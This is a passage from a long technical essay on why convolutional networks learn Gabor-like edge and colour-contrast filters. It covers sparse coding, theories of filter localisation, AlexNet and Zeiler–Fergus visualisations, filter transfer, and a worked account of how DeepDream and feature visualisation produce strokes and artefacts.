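Later sparse models reproduced the variety of receptive-field shapes that physiologists had measured. Rehn and Sommer's model, for example, limited how many units could be active at once. Another change was to use an overcomplete code, which has more patterns than a complete description of the image requires. Olshausen and Field had already considered this in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Their 1996 experiments had used no more patterns than pixels, with 192 patterns for 256 pixels in one and 144 for 144 in the other.

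In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) used a convolutional version of sparse coding, in which each pattern can occur at every position. This version is overcomplete even with few patterns, and training it on natural scenes produced centre-surround blobs, corners, curves and crosses as well as stripes.

They then tested whether these shapes help describe real cells, using the responses of 1,413 V1 neurons in two macaques to as many as 9,500 black-and-white patterns. Models with a fixed first layer of the learned shapes predicted the responses better than models with a fixed first layer of Gabor filters. The advantage was larger for cells that earlier work had found to be selective for complex patterns. This supports the newer sparse codes as a description of V1, although a filter can help predict responses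 even if no single cell computes it.

### Classifiers without a sparsity term

An image classifier is trained only to reduce its errors, without a sparsity term or any requirement that its units be independent. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that such training can be enough to produce localised filters, provided the images are not Gaussian.

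Ingrosso and Goldt used a fully connected network in which each of the 100 hidden units had a separate weight for every pixel of a 28 by 28 image, so nothing in the design made the filters small. They created synthetic images by drawing smooth Gaussian noise and passing each pixel through a function that pushes values towards two extremes, which creates sharp boundaries between dark and bright regions. The network learned to distinguish images with small regions from images with large ones, with over 98% accuracy. About half of the units developed weights concentrated in one small area, while the weights of the others formed mixtures of waves.

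As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the training on Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance. The accuracy was only slightly lower, but every unit became a mixture of waves. Their analysis of a single simplified neuron shows why. Leaving aside the averaging over the two classes, its weights change during training according to:

change in *w* = *a* × *Cw* + *b* × *T*(*w*, *w*, *w*)

*C* is the covariance matrix from the PCA argument, and *T* is the fourth-order cumulant, which measures the dependence among four pixels that pairwise statistics do not account for. For Gaussian images *T* is zero, so only the first term remains and the weights settle into a few waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second term from the equation for the non-Gaussian images, localisation disappeared there too. They established the Gaussian case mathematically for this one neuron, but found the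 localised solutions by solving the equation numerically.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out when a single neuron with a rectifier learns a localised filter. Early in training, the statistics of individual pixels determine how fast each part of the filter grows. If growth is more than proportional to current strength, an area that starts slightly stronger outgrows the rest, and the filter ends up concentrated there. If growth is less than proportional, the differences even out and the filter becomes flat or wavy.

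Lufkin and colleagues argue that the first case requires pixel values with clearly negative excess kurtosis, meaning values that cluster at two extremes. They base this rule on an approximation and on simulations. In 26 of 28 runs, their equation predicted the exact pixel where the filter would peak.

They proved that, under a mild condition on the two covariances, the neuron's weights can only settle into sine waves for a broad class of "elliptical" distributions, in which images of equal probability lie on an ellipse. Some of these distributions are far from Gaussian, with infinite kurtosis, so non-Gaussian statistics alone are not enough to produce edge filters, and the kind matters.

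In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, which trained on synthetic data, the excess kurtosis of the filters' weighted sums fell as the filters localised, but in networks that train on photographs it rises. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt tracked it in the first layers of three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. It started near zero, climbed steeply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. In AlexNet, the Gabor-like filters appeared during the climb. ICA can exploit a departure from the Gaussian in either direction, and it found localised filters in data on which Lufkin and colleagues' neuron fails to develop them. The theory of the single neuron therefore cannot simply carry over to photographs.

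Another limitation, which Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge, is that their filters are local but have no preferred orientation or phase. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt still describe it as an open challenge to design synthetic data from which a network would learn filters that are both localised and oriented.

### How training finds the signal at all

Other theorems concern how much data it takes to find a non-Gaussian pattern. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt hid one such pattern in otherwise Gaussian data with *d* inputs and proved that the usual ICA algorithm needs about *d*⁴ examples to recover it in one step. Ordinary gradient training on one example at a time needs about *d*³. For the 147 inputs of a conv2d0 filter, ignoring constant factors, that is 467 million examples for ICA and 3 million for gradient training. On actual ImageNet patches, the ICA algorithm made progress with only about 2*d*²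 examples. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to the strong non-Gaussian structure of photographs, but they have not proved it.

The 1/*f* spectrum may also help. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace. At first it did equally well on test patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the unswapped ones, so it had begun to use phase, which carries the information about edges. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports the same progression from simple to higher-order statistics on a different kind of synthetic data.

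In a second experiment, Ricci and colleagues removed the differences in amplitude between cotton and lace, so that only phase could separate them. The network learned much faster when both classes kept a natural spectrum than when all amplitudes were equal. A deeper convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes behaved the same way.

Their explanation is that a steep spectrum concentrates most of the variance in a few directions. Training finds those directions quickly and then has only a small space to search for phase. For a flat spectrum, they proved that a single neuron with *N* inputs needs on the order of *N*³ examples. For a steep one, they conjecture that slightly more than *N* would be enough, but one step of the proof is missing. In both cases the patterns to find are a sine and a cosine wave of one frequency, so the result concerns the speed of learning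 and does not explain why filters become local.

If the statistics of photographs shape the filters, the labels should matter little. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) supports this for most of a network, but not for the first layer. In the later layers, networks trained on three photograph collections had filters made up of the same basic spatial patterns, and these patterns emerged largely intact without labels.

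Not every network trained on photographs develops edge filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that first-layer filters trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, show patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. On a measure of how strongly a filter favours one spatial frequency, networks with ordinary training averaged 1.99 and untrained networks averaged 1.73, a difference well within the spread among filters.

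## 2012 to 2014: edge and colour filters appear in trained networks

AlexNet is the standard example of a classifier with learned edge filters. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had five guesses at the category of each photograph. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports an error rate of 16.4% for five copies of AlexNet with averaged outputs, compared with 26.2% for the best entry that was not a convolutional network.

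AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels, so each filter has 363 weights. Training on category labels alone turned many of the filters into Gabor-like stripes at various angles and spatial frequencies. Most of the others became soft blobs of contrasting colours.

Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network between two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a blog summary of their paper of the same title, the filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour, while most of those on the other were colour-specific.

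Krizhevsky and colleagues saw the colour filters form on one processor in every training run, although nobody had assigned them there and either processor could end up with them. They attributed this split to the limited connections between the processors. A second-layer filter in AlexNet has 5 × 5 × 48 weights, so it receives activations only from the 48 first-layer filters on its own processor, and the two halves of the network first mix in the third layer.

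### What a colour filter computes

A colour-contrast filter has positive weights for one colour and negative weights for another. Take three filters of 3 by 3 pixels:

- The brightness-edge filter has rows of −1, 0, 1, the same for red, green and blue.
- The colour-blob filter has a weight of 1 for red and −1 for green at all nine pixels, and ignores blue.
- The colour-edge filter has 1 for red and −1 for green in the left column, the opposite signs in the right column, and zeros elsewhere.

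Let a bright grey pixel have the values 10, 10, 10 for red, green and blue, a red pixel 10, 0, 0 and a green one 0, 10, 0. Before the rectifier, the sums are:

| Patch | Brightness edge | Colour blob | Colour edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black left column, grey elsewhere | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Even red | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Red left column, green elsewhere | 0 | −30 | 60 |

The brightness-edge filter misses the border between red and green because the three values add up to 10 on both sides. The two colour filters miss the grey edge because red and green change by the same amount there.

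This division also removes redundancy. In photographs, the red and green values of a pixel mostly rise and fall together, since more light raises both. Suppose that each has a variance of 1 and that their covariance is *c*. Then:

variance of (*R* + *G*)/√2 = 1 + *c*

variance of (*R* − *G*)/√2 = 1 − *c*

covariance of the two = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

If *c* is 0.9, the sum has 95% of the variance and the difference has 5%, and the two are uncorrelated. A filter for the difference therefore picks up a small signal that brightness filters would miss.

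Separating colour from form has a more practical benefit for classification. Cars come in many colours but have similar outlines, so an outline detector that works for any colour is useful for all of them. Covering eight edge orientations and six colours takes 48 filters if every combination has its own, but 14 if orientation and colour have separate filters, whose outputs later layers can combine. Separate filters also help with shadows. A shadow on a grey road makes a strong brightness edge but no colour edge, which suggests that the line is not the border of an object. The separation is imperfect because a shadow that halves the light on a red wall also halves the difference between its red and green values, which creates a colour edge.

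### Projecting activations back to pixels

First-layer filters are easy to display as small colour pictures, because each weight belongs to a pixel. The weights of deeper filters belong to activations instead, so they do not form a picture. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University got round this with a "deconvnet", which runs the network's operations backwards:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record which position held the largest activation in each pooling window.
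2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position.
4. Set negative values to zero, then apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer below until the result is an image.

They did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit across the ImageNet validation photographs. Units in the second layer responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, while units in the third responded to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Units in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training photographs, whereas the upper ones took 40 to 50.

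The recorded positions come from one photograph, so the reconstruction resembles a piece of that photograph with the influential parts emphasised, rather than the pattern that would excite the unit most. The method also depends on pooling. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method produced no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers of a network without max pooling. Zeiler and Fergus checked some of their reconstructions independently by covering parts of photographs with a grey square. The unit's activation fell sharply when the square hid the structure visible in the reconstruction.

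### Dead filters and aliasing

The same pictures showed flaws in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters mostly had very high or very low spatial frequencies, and some were "dead", with no distinct pattern. The second layer showed aliasing, in which fine stripes produce the same signal as broad ones.

Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on the first layer's stride of 4. Suppose the image contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter applied every 4 pixels samples them at 0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of a cycle, then at 0 again. The output therefore repeats every 20 pixels, as it would for stripes four times as broad. A stride of 2 gives two and a half samples per cycle, enough to preserve the true spacing.

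They reduced the filter size from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. This produced more distinct first-layer filters, with fewer dead ones, and removed the aliasing in the second layer. A single network's error on the validation photographs fell from 18.1% to 16.5% when it was allowed five guesses per photograph, and from 40.5% to 38.4% when it was allowed one. Because they changed size and stride together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, has the same filter size and stride.

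A network's design influences its filters, as do the photographs it trains on. Zeiler and Fergus's network trained on the same photographs as AlexNet, but two design choices gave its first layer a different range of frequencies.

### Moving filters to another task

If first-layer filters reflect photographs in general, a network should be able to use filters that another network learned for different categories. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. Then they copied the first *n* layers of the network trained on A, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those remaining layers on B.

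As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B itself, because freezing layers can itself lower accuracy. Neighbouring layers learn together, and new upper layers may not rediscover weights that fit the frozen ones. Accuracy in the control did drop when the cut fell in the middle of the network, even though the task was the same.

With one or two layers copied from network A, accuracy on set B was almost the same as that of a network trained entirely on B. It fell slightly with three copied layers and further with four or more. In a harder version of the test, one set contained man-made things and the other natural ones. With the most layers copied, the drop in accuracy reached 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

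Yosinski and colleagues also froze layers of random filters, because good transfer would mean little if random filters worked just as well. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. So the learned first layer is useful as well as general, at least in this network. Earlier researchers had found random filters nearly as good as learned ones, but with smaller networks and far fewer photographs.

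In some more recent networks, later layers also transfer well between tasks, not just the early layers with edge and colour filters. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2024) repeated the split between man-made and natural objects with ResNet50, a deeper network with more modern training. ResNet50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy even with all 49 convolutional layers frozen, while smaller networks of the same family lost much more.

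### The same shapes in newer architectures

In most networks, the filters of deeper layers look like noise when plotted as grids of weights. Depthwise-separable networks are an exception because they keep spatial patterns apart from the mixing of units. They apply a separate flat filter to each unit's output and then mix the results with 1 by 1 filters, whereas an ordinary filter extends through all the units of the previous layer.

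Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million 7 by 7 filters and a similar number of 5 by 5 filters from such networks. They trained a small network to compress each filter to a single number and rebuild the filter from it, then labelled by eye the shapes that appeared across the range of that number. They found about ten shapes, which were bright or dark centres with an opposite surround, crosses, edges and lines.

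The centre-surround shape is a difference of Gaussians, meaning a narrow bell curve minus a wide one, which is also the usual model for Kuffler's retinal ganglion cells. The edge and line shapes resemble its first and second derivatives. For a single bell curve, these are proportional to:

first derivative: −*x* × exp(−*x*²/2σ²)

second derivative: (*x*²/σ² − 1) × exp(−*x*²/2σ²)

The first derivative of a Gaussian is positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other, like the Gabor edge filter with ψ = −π/2 but with the signs reversed. The second derivative is negative in the middle with positive flanks, like a sign-reversed Gabor line filter with ψ = 0. On a grid only 7 pixels wide, which has room for about one cycle, Gaussian derivatives and Gabor functions look much alike. A good match with Gabor functions therefore does not rule out Gaussian derivatives, which some vision researchers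 think describe simple cells better.

Babaiee and colleagues counted a filter as classified if it came close enough to one of the rebuilt shapes, using a cutoff that they chose:

| Network | Filters classified |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny | 97% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 95% |
| HorNet tiny | 81% |
| MogaNet small | 79% |
| ConvMixer | 57% |

These shapes occur at every depth, but a deep filter's input is a map of earlier activations. A deep centre-surround filter therefore resembles a retinal cell only in its weights. It might detect an isolated patch of fur, for example, rather than a spot of light.

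In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues transferred only these flat filters between ConvNeXt networks and found no loss of accuracy at any depth. The 1 by 1 filters were still trained, so this was an easier test than the one by Yosinski and colleagues. Accuracy was 86.9% with the original filters, 86.2% after random shuffling between layers, and 86.9% when the filters from the first three layers were used throughout the network.

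Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the set to eight filters and reported that networks using only these frozen filters exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Most of the thousands of learned filters were approximately one of the eight multiplied by a constant, with another constant added. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) compares them with Gaussians and Gaussian derivatives from scale-space theory, which studies images at different degrees of blur.

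Ordinary networks show some of the same uniformity. Gavrikov and Keuper's *CNN Filter DB* (2022) compares 1.4 billion 3 by 3 filters from hundreds of networks, including some trained on brain scans or handwritten characters, and finds fairly similar distributions across datasets and tasks. Networks that were too large for their task had less varied filters, and many of those filters had weights close to zero.

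Vision transformers also begin with learned filters, which they apply to each square patch of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2020, plotted the principal components of these filters and saw plausible building blocks for the fine structure of a patch. A principal component can mix many filters, so this plot doesn't establish that the individual filters are Gabor-like. ConvNeXt and its relatives cut the image into patches in the same way, and Babaiee and colleagues describe their first-layer filters as Gabor-like in *Unveiling the Unseen*.

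### Networks with ready-made Gabor filters

If training tends to find Gabor-like filters anyway, supplying them in advance should help most when there are too few photographs to learn them from. Alekseev and Bobe, whose first layer could only take the form of Gabor functions, tested it on two smaller collections besides ImageNet:

| Collection | Photographs | Ordinary first layer | Gabor first layer |
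|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs Cats | 25,000 | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| AffectNet (facial expressions) | 250,000 | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 56.7% | 56.0% |

They suggested that the gain disappears on ImageNet because its images contain fewer Gabor-like features. This is hard to believe, because ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs and cats. The number of photographs in each collection is a simpler explanation, although the networks used on each collection also differed.

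Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, put fixed Gabor filters in front of three networks. They took greyscale photographs of ten objects from four distances, trained the networks on photographs from one distance and tested them on the others. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four choices of training distance.

| Network | No Gabor filters | One phase | Two phases | Two phases and two scales |
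|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.4% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | 92.1% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 94.4% |

Only AlexNet, the shallowest of the three networks, improved with every version. Morita and Okuno found no significant difference for the other two. A single phase of training on the closest photographs lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 90.9% to 80.1%. A narrow set of edge filters discards information that a deeper network can use.

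### Where the pattern fails

*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) contains a counterexample to Yosinski and colleagues' claim that Gabor and colour filters appear almost regardless of the training objective. An algorithm groups photographs by the activations they produce in AlexNet, which then learns to predict the groups instead of human labels. On ordinary colour photographs, most first-layer filters captured only colour, perhaps because colour is an easy way to group pictures. Edge detectors appeared when the photographs first went through a Sobel filter, but this fixed filter had already extracted the edges.

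Zeiler and Fergus trained their network from scratch on a small collection, Caltech-101, using 30 photographs from each of about 100 categories, and it reached 46.5% accuracy. When all layers except the last came from training on ImageNet, accuracy was 86.5%. A simple classifier that used only the ImageNet-trained first layer reached 44.8%, almost as much as the entire network trained from scratch.

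In depthwise networks, filter quality also depends on the amount of training data. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, filters learned from about 2,000 flower photographs lowered accuracy on food photographs by 8.2 percentage points, compared with filters learned from the food photographs themselves. Filters learned from 75,000 food photographs raised accuracy on flowers by 2.5 points.

Training sometimes breaks down. Yosinski and colleagues' network reached 38.4% accuracy when trained on 250 photographs from each of 1,000 categories, but with 100 per category it reached only 0.1%, no better than guessing. Zeiler and Fergus found that a few first-layer filters grew until they dominated the rest, so they had to cap the size of the weights.

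Such failures may be more common in training than in published networks. Yosinski and colleagues wrote in 2014 that getting anything other than edge and colour filters in the first layer from natural images raised "suspicion of poorly chosen hyperparameters or a software bug". Researchers who see speckle there are therefore likely to change the settings and train again, so published networks are partly selected for having edge and colour filters.

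## 2015: DeepDream, and why early layers draw strokes

Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions could only emphasise pieces of an existing photograph. DeepDream changes the photograph itself.

Alexander Mordvintsev, who invented DeepDream, worked on Google's SafeSearch team in Zurich, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results, and studied neural networks on the side. In an interview for Jason Bailey's *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (2019), he recalls waking from a nightmare and starting an experiment at two in the morning. He wanted to raise a photograph's resolution by having a network add realistic detail. He says the network "added some details, but not the ones I expected".

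Arthur I. Miller's *DeepDream: How Alexander Mordvintsev Excavated the Computer's Hidden Layers* dates that night to 18 May 2015, although one of the early images Bailey published is dated 16 May. According to Miller, the starting picture was of a cat, and the result was a creature with extra eyes on its head and haunches and dog-like features all over its body. ImageNet has about 120 categories of dog, so the network had learned many dog features.

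Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic idea behind DeepDream in 2009, according to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). They altered an image step by step to increase a chosen activation. An Oxford team had also altered images to match the activations produced by a given photograph. Mordvintsev's version increased the activations instead of matching them, and added random shifts and several image sizes.

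Mordvintsev and colleagues published the method in June 2015. They explained the strokes and ornament only briefly, saying that lower layers are sensitive to basic features such as edges and their orientations. That is correct, but sensitivity to edges could also have produced only sharper outlines in the photograph. New lines appear and flow together because of how the algorithm works.

### The algorithm

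Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released their code on 1 July 2015. In Jovian's copy, it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer. The default is inception_4c/output, a later layer. For strokes, the example uses inception_3b/5x5_reduce.
2. Make three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before. The cloud photograph is 1,024 pixels wide, so its copies are about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide. Start with the smallest.
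3. Shift the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. Whatever leaves at one border comes back in at the opposite one.
4. Run the network as far as the chosen layer.
5. Work backwards from the activations to the pixels to find the gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each pixel would have on the layer's total response. Training uses the same calculation to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
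6. Divide the gradient by its average size, multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the image. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the average colour value therefore changes by 1.5.
7. Undo the shift and cut off any values below 0 or above 255.
8. Carry out steps 3 to 7 ten times.
9. Subtract the original photograph, which leaves only the added detail. Enlarge this detail by 1.4, add it to the next larger copy of the photograph and go back to step 3.

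Four sizes with ten steps each make 40 steps, so the average colour value can move by at most about 60 levels.

The "total response" in step 5 is half the sum of the squared activations:

*J* = ½ Σ *a*²

The derivative of *a*²/2 is *a*, so each activation influences the image in proportion to its strength. The division in step 6 lets the same step size work for any layer, even though gradients can differ greatly in size between layers.

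TensorFlow's later tutorial changes most of the settings:

| Setting | 2015 code | TensorFlow tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV1 | InceptionV3 |
| Quantity to increase | Half the sum of squared activations | Mean activation of each chosen layer |
| Step size, in colour levels | 1.5 times the gradient divided by its average size | About 1.3 times the gradient divided by its standard deviation |
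| Steps at each size | 10 | 50 or 100 |
| Image sizes | 4, each 1.4 times the last | 5, each 1.3 times the last |

Both versions produce strokes from lower layers and objects from higher ones, so this difference does not depend on the exact settings.

### What happens in a single linear layer

A simplified case illustrates why some patterns grow faster than others. The derivation assumes one convolutional layer with a stride of 1, a constant step size η, and no bias, rectifier or pooling.

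A row of pixels with the values 1, 0, −1, 0, repeated, where 0 is mid-grey, is a grating with one cycle every 4 pixels. The filter −1, 0, 1 subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour and gives the activations 0, −2, 0, 2. To find the gradient, the backward pass applies the same filter in reverse, which gives 4, 0, −4, 0, or 4 times the original row. With η = 0.1, one step adds a tenth of the gradient, and the row becomes 1.4, 0, −1.4, 0. The stripes stay in place, but their contrast is 40% higher.

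Every grating behaves this way. A filter multiplies a grating by some factor, its gain at that frequency, and may shift its phase. The backward pass multiplies by the same gain again and shifts the phase back. The gradient is therefore the original grating times the squared gain. With several filters, the squared gains add up:

*G*(*f*) = Σ |*W*ₖ(*f*)|²

Here *W*ₖ(*f*) is the gain of filter *k* at spatial frequency *f*. If *X*(*f*) is the image's component at that frequency, one step gives:

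new *X*(*f*) = *X*(*f*) + η*G*(*f*)*X*(*f*) = (1 + η*G*(*f*)) × *X*(*f*)

After *n* steps, the component has grown by a factor of (1 + η*G*(*f*))ⁿ. For the filter −1, 0, 1, *G* is 4 sin²(2π*f*), with *f* in cycles per pixel along the row. With η = 0.1:

| Grating | *G* | Growth in one step | Growth in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, one cycle every 4 pixels | 4 | 1.4 | 837 |
| Vertical, one cycle every 12 pixels | 1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
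| Vertical, one cycle every 2 pixels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal, any width | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A four-to-one ratio in gain thus becomes a ratio of about 124 to one in growth. In a typical photograph, where power falls as 1/*f*², the 12-pixel grating starts three times as strong as the 4-pixel one, but the 4-pixel grating overtakes it after five steps.

The same formula shows that strokes appear only if the filters favour some patterns over others, as edge filters do. Random speckle filters have, on average, the same gain at every frequency. A layer with many of them would have a nearly constant *G*, so amplifying it would only raise the contrast of the photograph.

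The actual code amplifies the favoured pattern by much less than a factor of 837. It divides each step by the size of the gradient, so η shrinks as the pattern grows, and it keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. The pattern still grows relative to the others at every step, but more slowly.

A linear layer also multiplies a component by the same factor everywhere in the picture, so it cannot strengthen vertical lines in one place and horizontal lines in another. If its filters cover all orientations equally, *G* is the same for every orientation, so the layer favours certain stripe widths but no particular direction.

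### What the rectifier changes

With a rectifier, a unit influences the image only where its activation is above zero. For example, the 3 by 3 edge filter with a bias of −5 strengthens a strong vertical edge but does not change a very faint one.

Amplification therefore becomes local. Suppose that at one position a vertical filter gives a sum of 7 and a horizontal filter gives 4, before a bias of −5 is added to each. The activations are 2 and 0, so only vertical stripes grow there. A few pixels away, the horizontal filter may give the larger sum. A faint edge in the photograph, such as the border of a cloud, can thus determine the direction of the strokes around it if it pushes a unit over its threshold. In nearly uniform areas, camera noise can have the same effect.

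When two units are active at the same position, the objective affects their relative strength. Suppose their activations are 2 and 1, and their filters have length 1 and are at right angles, so that neither affects the other. With η = 0.1, maximising half the sum of squares raises the activations to 13.5 and 6.7 after 20 steps, so the stronger pattern stays twice as strong. Maximising the plain sum, which is close to what the TensorFlow tutorial does, raises them only to 4 and 3, which brings them closer in relative strength.

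MIT CSAIL's copy of the network definition applies the rectifier as a separate step after inception_3b/5x5_reduce, the example layer for strokes. Debian's *pycaffe.py*, part of the software that runs the network, stops the forward pass at the layer the user names. The code therefore appears to square the sums before the rectifier, so a sum of −30 counts as much as one of 30. Each of the 32 filters then amplifies both its preferred pattern and whatever most strongly suppresses it. The rectifiers in the earlier layers still work normally, so the choice of pattern remains local.

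### From short edges to long strokes

A filter adds its whole pattern to an image patch, even when the patch contains only part of it. Suppose a vertical edge fills the top two rows of a 3 by 3 patch (0, 10, 10 in each), and the third row is 5, 5, 5. Without a bias, the edge filter's activation is 10 + 10 + 0 = 20. With η = 0.1, this unit adds −2, 0, 2 to every row, so the third row becomes 3, 5, 7 and the edge is one row longer.

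One row lower, the filter covers only one row of the old edge. Its activation there is 10, and it adds a fainter edge to the row below. In the next step, both new rows contribute to the activations and the edge grows again. Two short segments that line up can grow towards each other in this way and join. If they are slightly out of line, a tilted filter may respond most strongly in the gap, and the join becomes a bend.

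In inception_3b/5x5_reduce, the receptive fields are up to 59 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, so each pixel lies within about 50 of them, although it has little influence on fields where it is near the border. Unlike a random patchwork of directions, a line that continues smoothly from one field to the next can raise the activations in all of them.

The width of the strokes depends on the image sizes as well as on the filters. A pattern with a 4-pixel cycle in the smallest copy has an 11-pixel cycle in the finished picture, because the code enlarges that copy in three steps. The same pattern in the next three copies ends up with cycles of 7.8, 5.6 and 4 pixels. The code therefore draws broad strokes first, then finer ones over and between them. The TensorFlow tutorial introduces several sizes because its first attempt, which used only one, was noisy and all the patterns appeared at the same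 scale.

The 2015 code can also use its own output as the next input, after enlarging it by about 5%. After enough repetitions, the starting photograph no longer matters, and some patterns recur more often than others. The artist Gene Kogan combined repeated zooming with switching between layers in *Deepdream prototypes* (2015). He found "chalice-like bowls" when he enhanced layers such as inception_3a/relu_5x5_reduce.

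A unit in that layer covers only 27 pixels, so it is unlikely to detect bowls. Zooming is a simpler explanation, because at 5% per round a small curve doubles in size in about 14 rounds, and the network keeps adding lines that continue it. Kogan also alternated between layers, so another layer may have contributed. Shapes in a repeatedly processed picture are therefore poor evidence of what a single unit detects.

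### One unit instead of a whole layer

DeepDream amplifies all the units of a layer together. To find out what each unit responds to, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead maximised the activation of one unit at a time, usually at all positions. They started from random noise to keep the content of a photograph out of the result. Their article *Feature Visualization* (Google Research, 2017) describes a progression in InceptionV1 from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

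Maximising a simple edge unit at every position fills the image with stripes of one orientation, while maximising the whole layer produces a mix of orientations whose placement depends on the photograph. The layer picture also does not show how information is divided among the units. If two units have activations 3 and 4, their squares add up to 25. Two other units that represent the same information along rotated axes might have activations 5 and 0, and their squares would also add up to 25.

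Optimising an image can isolate what activates a unit better than collecting photographs that activate it strongly, because those photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside the cause. If a unit responds to fur, the photographs that activate it most will be full of dogs. But the network can also learn these associations during training. When Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised images of dumbbells, the images also contained muscular arms, perhaps because the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm.

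A single optimised image can also mislead by showing only one of the patterns that a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, whose image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then optimised several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. All of them had the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The same method showed that another unit, in a later layer, responded to cats, foxes and cars. However, Olah and colleagues warn that the penalty can introduce unrelated details.

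Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, released these tools as a software library called Lucid, which also produces DeepDream images.

### Checkerboards and other artefacts

Starting from noise and simply maximising a unit's activation does not work well. Olah and colleagues found that this fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. These patterns resemble adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

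Stride is part of the cause. Filters in conv2d0 are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so pixels along a row lie alternately under four filter positions and three. In two dimensions, a pixel lies under 16, 12 or 9 positions. If every position contributed equally, some pixels would change almost twice as fast as their diagonal neighbours, and a checkerboard would appear even if the unit did not respond more strongly to one. Max pooling adds to the unevenness because only the largest activation in each window passes the gradient back. Olah and colleagues consider strides and pooling an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

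The random shifts in DeepDream reduce this problem. A shift by an odd number of pixels puts the heavily covered positions where the lightly covered ones were, so over many steps the checkerboard partly averages out, while an actual edge keeps growing. TensorFlow's tutorial, which processes large pictures in tiles, also uses shifts to keep the borders between tiles from becoming visible.

For single units, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels at each step, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, changed its size by up to 5% and shifted it again. This removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Other researchers blurred the image or penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also weakens the edges that early units detect. Generative models give the most realistic pictures, but make it unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

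Olah and colleagues also changed how the search updates the image. They represented the image as a sum of sine waves and scaled the waves so that each frequency had equal power in typical photographs. With this scaling, broad patterns change faster and fine ones change more slowly. The images improved considerably, but the researchers could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads to a different result.

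*Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects that researchers adjust these methods until the pictures make sense to people. The objection is fair, because units do respond to the fine patterns, and removing them hides part of the units' behaviour. Their absence from a polished visualization is therefore no evidence that a unit ignores them. But photographs rarely contain a checkerboard aligned with the pixel grid, so such a pattern is a poor guide to what the unit responds to in photographs.

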